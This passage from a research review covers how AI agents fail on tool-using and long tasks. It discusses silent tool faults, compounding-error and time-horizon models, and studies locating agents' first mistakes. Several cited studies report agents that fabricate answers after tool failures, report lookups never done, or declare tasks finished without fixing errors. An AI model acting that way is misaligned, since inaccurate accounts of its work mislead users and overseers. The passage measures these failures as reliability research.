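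Data can also be out of date. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, includes stale values among its silent errors, along with wrong categories and altered numbers. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, argues that a fault can arise anywhere between the agent, the wrapper code, the API and the tool, not only in the database or program at the end of the chain.

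Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database, a denied permission or a result with half its rows missing. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known solution. Over 2,100 runs, agents gave the correct answer in 46%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37%, and asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17%.

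Kaynar and colleagues call this last group "fabricated", but it also includes errors the agent did not invent. In one run, a file tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. If nothing in the task indicated that rows were missing, this would not count as the agent's mistake under Rahman and colleagues' rule of judging a decision by the evidence available at the time.

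Partial results were the most dangerous fault for every agent and led to fabricated answers in 38% of runs. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, agents fabricated answers in 15% of runs and failed honestly in 78%. The 38% probably understates the danger, because the partial-result fault had nothing to damage in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. In a separate comparison, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents answered correctly in 42% of runs with misleading partial data and in 56% with an empty result. An empty result is not always safe either, as the query about the bonding station showed.

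Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. Their statistics support the comparison, but the type of fault explains only 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explains 4%. The choice of model still matters in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly at similar rates, 63% and 68%, but Haiku fabricated answers in 19% of runs and DeepSeek in under 6%.

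### Why an error message is easier to handle

Kraishan measured whether agents react to a fault at all. In tasks involving file systems, share trading and travel booking, six models faced one of four faults. Three of the faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed argument. The fourth altered the content of a successful result, for instance by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. A language model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem, without knowing which fault had occurred. It agreed with a human coder in 86% of the cases both labelled.

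Agents reacted to 91% of the explicit errors and 59% of the altered results. The rates for the three explicit errors were within a point of each other, although the errors called for different responses. An agent can recognise an error message from its wording alone, but to recognise a wrong value it needs an expectation to compare the value with, such as a fuel tank's capacity when a tool reports more fuel than that. In the sales example, the agent would have needed to know how many rows the table should have. Requesting the table again would not have helped, because the fault persisted.

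An agent can also keep working with a wrong value if it looks plausible. When the agent is refused permission, it has no value to work with, so it has to find another route, admit failure or invent an answer.

The 59% figure should be compared with the rate of false alarms. Kraishan found that agents reported a problem in 27% of cases where the call had succeeded. Suppose one tool result in 100 is silently wrong and these rates hold. Among 1,000 results, an agent would object to about 6 of the 10 wrong ones and about 265 of the 990 correct ones. Nearly all its objections would be false alarms, so telling an agent to distrust any result it finds odd would create a lot of needless work.

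The rate of silent faults is hard to measure. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an automatic detector that flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. It also flagged 1.4% of clean synthetic workflows, so the 0.8% figure is a poor estimate of how many responses were faulty.

Having agents reason more has had mixed effects. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models reacted to faults 9 percentage points less often and recovered no more often. But Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose by 8 points when they removed written reasoning from their agents. The two studies measured different things. Kraishan also counted only what an agent wrote, so a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it would be recorded as missing it.

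Instructions have also had mixed effects. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking two Claude models to check every result, but their detection of altered values did not improve. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents that had no value to report because a tool had failed asserted one anyway, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The main influence on this behaviour was whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the behaviour roughly tenfold. This sentence gave agents a way to report a failure, whereas Kraishan had asked them to find one.

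In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, agents that were warned a result was suspect still gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. This fell to 18% when the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined". Allowing that answer made no difference without the warning.

For any of this to work, the harness has to preserve the signal that a call failed. Anthropic's interface and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, both let software mark a call as failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed programs that run models or route requests to them and found none that add this mark themselves, so if the harness passes on a failure as ordinary text, these programs will leave it unmarked.

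Error messages can be wrong too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes calls that take effect even though the agent receives a timeout or an error. If the agent tries again without checking, it may carry out the same action twice.

Benchmarks can also miss the silent faults they are meant to measure. In Kraishan's trials, runs with an altered tool result left the files, bookings and accounts in the same state as a fault-free run 60% of the time. Two fault-free runs matched each other 63% of the time, so a test of the final state would barely detect the fault, even if the agent had told the user something false. *Outcome Monitors* reports that corrupted values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and that about two thirds of those runs still passed.

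## How fast do small errors add up over a long chain?

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right is fairly reliable over three steps and almost certain to fail over a hundred. The usual starting model assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step makes the whole task fail.

Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, three with p³, and n steps with

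P(n) = pⁿ.

At 95% per step, a task of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same formula gives the length of task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, so the length is

H(s) = ln(s) / ln(p).

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69, steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it falls to 50% after about 693 steps. When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly minus the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

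| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 6.6 steps | 0.1 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13.5 steps | 0.2 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

The last column matters most when failure has serious consequences. An agent that completes 693-step tasks half the time can handle tasks of only 10 steps if it must succeed 99 times in 100.

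### Two readings of the formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that if a language model has a fixed chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that its output is still correct shrinks exponentially with length, so a long enough output is almost certain to contain an error.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. As accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, the 50% length doubles each time, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, so a single-step benchmark would show progress slowing while the 50% length kept doubling.

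The two readings agree on the formula. They differ on whether the error rate will keep falling, which the formula can't settle.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first step. Accuracy fell during the run, partly because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes.

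Models that reasoned before answering could carry out many more steps. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 in a single turn, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. Under the simple formula, a model needs about a fifth of the error rate to complete five times as many steps. Two models can therefore look equally good on a short test but differ greatly on a long task.

### A half-life for agents

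Few real tasks have a known number of steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

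Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate could explain how success falls with task length in METR's data. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given success so far, with minutes measured by how long a human would take.

This is the pⁿ model with very small steps. If a task of t minutes consists of N equal pieces and the agent fails each piece with probability λt/N, it completes the task with probability (1 − λt/N)^N. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

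S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

Ord's model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

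Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. By eye, these curves fitted some agents better than METR's own curve and others worse, and did about as well overall with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord called for a formal comparison. The results for humans looked different. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

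Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. METR's paper attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The two views are compatible. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but ten times more slowly.

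### Does the risk fall as the task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

The extra parameter k sets the shape of the curve. When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, it falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

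Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. Ord found this consistency more convincing than the better fit, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. Most agents had a k of about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower hazards throughout a task, but their k had hardly changed.

The middle three columns of the table show the chance of success these shapes imply for tasks half, twice and four times as long as the 50% horizon.

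| Shape k | Half as long | Twice as long | Four times as long | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 71% | 25% | 6% | 1/3 of T₅₀ | 1/69 of T₅₀ |
| 0.6 (most agents) | 63% | 35% | 20% | 1/7 of T₅₀ | 1/1,160 of T₅₀ |
| 0.37 (humans) | 58% | 41% | 31% | 1/21 of T₅₀ | 1/93,000 of T₅₀ |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 99% horizon is 104 seconds if k is 1 and 6 seconds if k is 0.6.

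The 6-second figure is unreliable because it depends on a part of the curve with very little data. METR's usual curve, the log-logistic, fits the results slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, it also gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, and the data can't show which curve is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

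### The same curve from a mixture of tasks

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that none of these curves can show whether the hazard falls during a task. Each point on a curve comes from different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task, equally common at every length. Its half-life is 160 minutes on the easy kind and 10 minutes on the hard kind, and the hazard is constant within each task. On 30-minute tasks, the agent completes 88% of the easy ones and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. It completes 39% of 60-minute tasks and 30% of 120-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard and the agent still completed 50% of 30-minute tasks, it would complete only 25% of 60-minute tasks and 6% of 120-minute tasks.

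The agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its remaining successes come from the easy ones, where its hazard was low from the start. A Weibull curve fitted to these figures would therefore have a k of about 0.4, even though the agent does not become more reliable as it works.

METR's results suggest that tasks of the same length differ this much. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

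Zhao proves that the problem is general. In Zhao's model, the hazard follows the same pattern in every task but is multiplied by that task's difficulty. A fitted Weibull k of 0.6 can then come from tasks whose shared k is any value from 0.6 up, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation where the hazard was constant within every task, the standard fit still returned a k of 0.53. Ord had raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote.

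The log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β), has a similar limit. A mixture of constant hazards can reproduce it exactly whenever β is 1 or less, which happens when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on this boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

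### What a second run adds

Running each task more than once helps distinguish the two explanations. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard and the agent succeeds half the time, two independent runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. In the mixture above, the agent also succeeds on half the 30-minute tasks, but two runs of the same task both succeed 39% of the time. The rate is higher because most successes come from easy tasks, which the agent would probably complete again.

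Zhao turns this into an estimate of k. In the model, a task with difficulty Z and length t succeeds with probability e^(−Z(t/c)^k), where c is a constant. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability:

e^(−2Z(t/c)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k)·t/c)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, two runs on a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a two-hour task. The matching length is more than two hours if the hazard falls during a task (3.2 hours for k = 0.6) and less than two hours if it rises. The mixture's success rate for single runs on 60-minute tasks is also 39%, so the method correctly finds a constant hazard.

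When Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs, none of the main analyses gave a 95% interval that pointed clearly to a falling hazard. The analyses pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer set of results and for all five in the older set.

The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, however. When the analysis included only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times from METR, none of the ten models in the newer set showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together tend to fail together, for example because of a shared server fault, the hazard will appear to rise when it doesn't. Zhao partly checked this by comparing runs from different batches, and the rise remained in three of five models in the newer set and all five in the older one.

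### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Using the method to infer anything about the hazard within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

Results recorded only at the end of a task usually can't show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail at each step as the task goes on. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. It might complete the first half of the longer tasks 80% of the time and, when it does, complete the second half 50% of the time. In that case, its chance of failing at each step rises during the task. Or the longer tasks might be harder throughout, so that it gets through each half about 63% of the time. The final success rate is about 40% in both cases.

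Zhao tested the assumption with a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step, it multiplies the previous result by the next number in a and adds the next number in b. Every result is a single digit, and ordinary software can check each one. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps, even though the sums and answers in those 24 steps were the same. Squaring the 24-step accuracy would have predicted 76% for all 48 steps, and the model was already below that halfway through.

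The effect appeared every time Zhao repeated the comparison on new problems. With Qwen3-8B, the gap ranged from 9.5 to 15.5 percentage points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b didn't make many mistakes until the problems were longer, and its gap between 48 and 96 steps was 31.5 points. Some of its longer runs gave no readable answer, but counting all of those as correct would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

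A 48-step problem has longer lists than a 24-step one and asks for more results. Zhao separated these effects by giving the models 48-item lists and adding a sentence that asked for only the first 24 results. For Qwen3-8B, the total gap was 9.5 points. The longer lists added 11.5 points and the request for more steps added 1.3, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The extra sentence seems to have helped slightly, which reduced the total. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the gap and the request for more steps for about a third.

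The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt, far less text than researchers usually use to study how models handle long inputs. It isn't clear why such a small addition did so much harm. The model may have had more trouble finding the right item, or it may have lost track of its reasoning, which was also about 40% longer.

Zhao checked every step, so the experiment also showed how the hazard changed within a run. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B in the first experiment, the actual chance was almost 50 percentage points below that prediction on average. For gpt-oss-20b over 96 steps, the gap was 13 points. This means the hazard rose during the task on at least some of these problems. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48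 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

These were arithmetic problems without tools, and Zhao doesn't claim that agents behave the same way. If an agent's longer tasks start with longer instructions, more files or more tool descriptions, its accuracy on short tasks will overstate its accuracy on even the opening steps of long ones. Benchmark designers could check this by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

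### When errors only add

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring result in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They give each response in a chain a distortion score between 0 and 1, based on how many of the expected facts are missing or wrong and how far the response has drifted in meaning. They prove that the total distortion over T tool calls grows at most in proportion to T and is unlikely to exceed its expected value by more than a multiple of √T.

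The linear growth follows from the scoring, since T scores of at most 1 can't add up to more than T. To bound how far the total can deviate from its expected value, Fan and colleagues consider the best possible forecast of the final total, updated after every response. This forecast is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. If one response can move the forecast by at most c, Azuma's inequality implies that the total exceeds its expected value by more than c√(2T ln 20) at most 5% of the time.

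To put a limit on c, they assume that the influence of any response fades as the chain continues. A factor β, below 1, sets how much influence survives from one step to the next, and B is the number of later queries that one response can directly affect. If βB is less than 1, the influences add up to a finite amount and

c = 1 + α/(1 − βB),

where α, at most 1, reflects how strongly the model reacts to changes in its input.

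This guarantee can be uninformative for short chains, because the margin it allows for deviations can be larger than T, and the total can't exceed T anyway. Fan and colleagues estimate β at about 0.7. In a simple chain with α = 1, c is then about 4.3, and the margin is larger than T for any chain of up to 112 calls.

In experiments with up to 60 tool calls, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters accumulated about 0.5 points of distortion per call. Over ten calls, the totals were about 5, below the predicted upper limits of about 9. Those limits were not hard to stay within, since the maximum possible total was 10.

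The assumptions also exclude some of the errors that matter most in tool chains. In ChemCrow's DEET run, the agent obtained a string for the molecule from its second call and used it in every later one, so the influence of a wrong string would not have faded over the run. The analysis also assumes that small changes to an input produce only small changes in the response, but changing one character in such a string can make it represent a different molecule. The tools in the experiments returned fixed, stored answers, so the results don't cover tools that behave unpredictably. Fan and colleagues recommend checking the chain against a reliable source about every nine steps, which would limit how far an error could travel.

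The paper's conclusion that its result "rules out exponential failure modes" applies to total distortion, not to the chance of completing a task. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right makes an average of one error in 20 steps and two in 40, so its expected errors grow linearly. Its chance of making no errors falls exponentially, from 36% over 20 steps to 13% over 40. The linear count may be the better guide for a report that can tolerate a few wrong details, but the chance of making no errors is the better guide when one wrong call ruins the result.

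### METR's recent measurements

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would have put it at 21 minutes. The measured 25 minutes is much closer to the Weibull figure, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce it just as well.

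The 50% horizon has grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact figure literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks and few of the remaining ones were long enough to test it.

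When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tests are "getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

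These horizons measure how long a task takes a person, so they can't be used as the number of steps in the pⁿ formula. METR notes that agents often need fewer actions than people do, for example because they write a program in one go instead of building it up gradually. A 12-hour horizon therefore can't be converted into the number of tool calls an agent can make before it goes wrong.

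## Where do failed runs first go wrong, and why does nothing stop them?

Success rates and time horizons show how often agents fail, but finding where a failed run went wrong requires reading its trajectory step by step. Rahman and colleagues did this for 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, which they call computer use, 565 on repairing software, and 102 on analysing biological data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, defined as the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained such a step and 0.73 on which step it was. A third person settled the disagreements.

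In 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, the annotators could not trace the failure to a single decision. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions. Their account of what happens after a first mistake therefore covers only the other 57% of failures and 343 runs in which the agent made a mistake but still solved the task.

### The commonest mistakes are mostly consequences

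For the software and terminal runs, human annotators checked every step, rather than stopping at the first mistake, and found 6,967 mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted these into families and labeled each one a root fault (a new error) or a cascade fault (one that follows from an earlier error). A second model agreed with Gemini reasonably well on the families (0.66) and on root versus cascade (0.64), but poorly on the 88 narrower categories (0.30), so only the broad groups are informative.

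The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Kind of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within this kind | Share of all root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 69% | 16% |
| Tool and environment | 7% | 75% | 11% |
| Memory | 1% | 74% | 2% |
| Five other kinds | 12% | 42% | 11% |

Action mistakes include commands that the environment rejects, wrong options and repeats of a command that has already failed. Only about a third of them are root faults. For example, an agent may type an invalid command because it wrongly assumed several steps earlier that a program was installed. Mistakes in reasoning, memory and assumptions about the environment are much more likely to be root faults.

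Rahman and colleagues conclude that action mistakes are mainly symptoms. Most of them are, but action mistakes are so common that they still form the largest single group of root faults. The figures for first mistakes support the conclusion better. Action accounts for 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning account for 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes.

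The mix of mistakes also changes during a run. Wrong assumptions about the environment and missing software make up 14% of mistakes in the first third and about 3% in the last third. Mistakes in checking the work or deciding that it is finished mostly happen near the end. The share of mistakes that are root faults falls from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last, partly because a step is much more likely to be wrong right after another wrong step.

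### How early a run goes wrong

In terminal tasks, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run lasted 24 steps. Software runs went wrong later, at a median of step 14, with a median length of 23. This may be because software agents often start by reading the code, and Rahman and colleagues don't count reading alone as a mistake.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed terminal runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for three points in each run, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels. The three points were the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. These came at median steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

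Agents usually had less time to repair the error than these medians suggest. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, and in 39% of runs there was no gap. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues labeled a run unrecoverable when they saw no recovery, which doesn't prove that recovery was impossible.

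One run by GPT-5 shows how an error can stay hidden. The task was to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository but wasn't in one.

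The two studies agree closely on when terminal runs go wrong, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because about 71% of the runs in *Failure as a Process* come from CodeTracer, a public collection that Rahman and colleagues also used.

Wang and colleagues studied a different kind of system, in which several agents with separate roles work on one task. They analysed 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection of 184. In some of the Who&When runs, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In others, a manager assembles a team of agents assigned expert roles. The remaining seven came from the traces behind MAST, a taxonomy that sorts multi-agent failures into 14 types.

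In the Who&When runs, the first error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the final wrong output followed after a median of another 67% of the run. Of the 95 failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, and 26% began with a fabrication, such as reporting a lookup the agent had never done. In some of these fabrications, an agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY`, and the tool reported success. In ten runs, the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered had never received the user's question.

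Claude, a language model, did all of this annotation, with a separate instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues had no human annotators to compare it with, but Who&When already contained human labels for the step that decided each failure. Claude chose the same step in 45% of runs and a step no more than one away in 59%. Its choice was earlier in 37 of the 88 runs and later in 11. Some of this difference arises because Claude was told to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented it. The 18% figure therefore depends partly on a definition that favours early steps.

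Wang and colleagues also show why labeling a run by its final symptom doesn't locate the fault. They assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. In 16 of these, the trouble began with a wrong decision, and in another 16 with a fabrication. In the rest, it began with a corrupted handoff between agents, a misread result or a faulty brief. A verifier that checked whether a fact had a source could have caught many of the fabrications, but it would have missed a correct, well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

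### False beliefs and forgotten instructions

Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors in terminal runs to agents misusing information they had or could have obtained. These include acting on an unchecked assumption (31% of all decisive errors) and ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement (15%). Lack of knowledge or ability accounts for 33%, and problems in the environment for most of the rest.

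A run by Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the largest group. The agent had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It used `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message `sudo: not found`. This means the program isn't installed, but the agent decided it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without `sudo` and then used `sudo` for something else, so the same message came back. The folder now existed, but the agent took the message as another sign that it lacked permission and eventually built a copy somewhere else. At the end, it checked the access rules on the copy and found them correct.

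Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they lack ability. This conclusion depends on counting unchecked assumptions as misused information. Without them, misused information would account for only 27% of decisive errors, less than lack of knowledge or ability. Knowing which assumptions to check could also count as an ability.

A fourth study finds that forgetting matters more. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled stages. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success fell gradually, then sharply, and the sharp drop came much sooner on websites than in databases. They report that planning errors and two kinds of memory failure become dominant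 as tasks get longer.

Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, attribute about 1% of mistakes to memory. Much of this disagreement comes from the categories. HORIZON's category "catastrophic forgetting" includes cases where the model stops following an instruction that is still in its context, such as when an agent filters a shop's listings for new products and later adds a refurbished one to the basket. Rahman and colleagues would probably count this as ignoring a constraint, which they file under planning. Zhao and colleagues would call it neglect of the specification. The three labels describe the same failure but would suggest different remedies. "Forgetting" might suggest a larger memory, which wouldn't help if the instruction is already in the context.

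HORIZON's labels also come from a language model. The model's labels agreed well with a human annotator's (0.84) on 40 failed runs, but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). The benchmark doesn't record where the first mistake occurred, so it can't confirm that runs go wrong early.

Its robot results need particular caution. With GPT-5-mini, success fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% on successively longer ones. But the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it had no chance to see that the robot had dropped a block and have it pick the block up again. The results show how planning gets harder with length, but not how well an agent recovers when it can observe its errors.

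### Noticing a mistake is not enough

After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. In 72.6%, it carried on without correcting the mistake, either by taking more actions or by declaring the task finished. All three happened together in only 13.7% of runs.

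Agents usually noticed a mistake because the environment returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents react much more often to explicit errors than to altered results.

The environment also made a large difference to whether agents recovered. When repairing software, agents missed 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback available. An agent repairing software can run the project's tests, which can reveal a problem it hasn't noticed and provide evidence that a repair has worked. Many terminal tasks offer no comparable check. For example, an agent may suspect that it has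 configured a server badly but have no simple way to find out whether its next attempt is better.

Within each kind of task, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed their mistake. When repairing software, they recovered in 76% of runs either way. In terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Combining the two groups would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed most of their mistakes in terminal tasks, where they rarely recovered.

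Rahman and colleagues didn't check the feedback explanation by adding tests to the same tasks or removing them. The two groups also differ in the kind of work and in how easily an agent can undo it. The researchers call the contrast "directional", meaning they trust its direction more than its exact size. In the few runs on biological data, agents missed their mistakes and failed to recover from them.

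Tests can also give false reassurance, since they catch only the faults they check for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of seven agent frameworks on security tasks, reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs.

*Failure as a Process* reports that successful and failed terminal runs received visible error signals about equally often, 74% and 72% of the time. But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This is compatible with the finding that noticing doesn't help, because the two studies measured different behaviour. Rahman and colleagues asked whether the agent acknowledged its first mistake, while Zhao and colleagues asked whether it acted on an error signal before recovery became impossible. These measures can differ because an agent may write that something has gone wrong and then continue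 as before.

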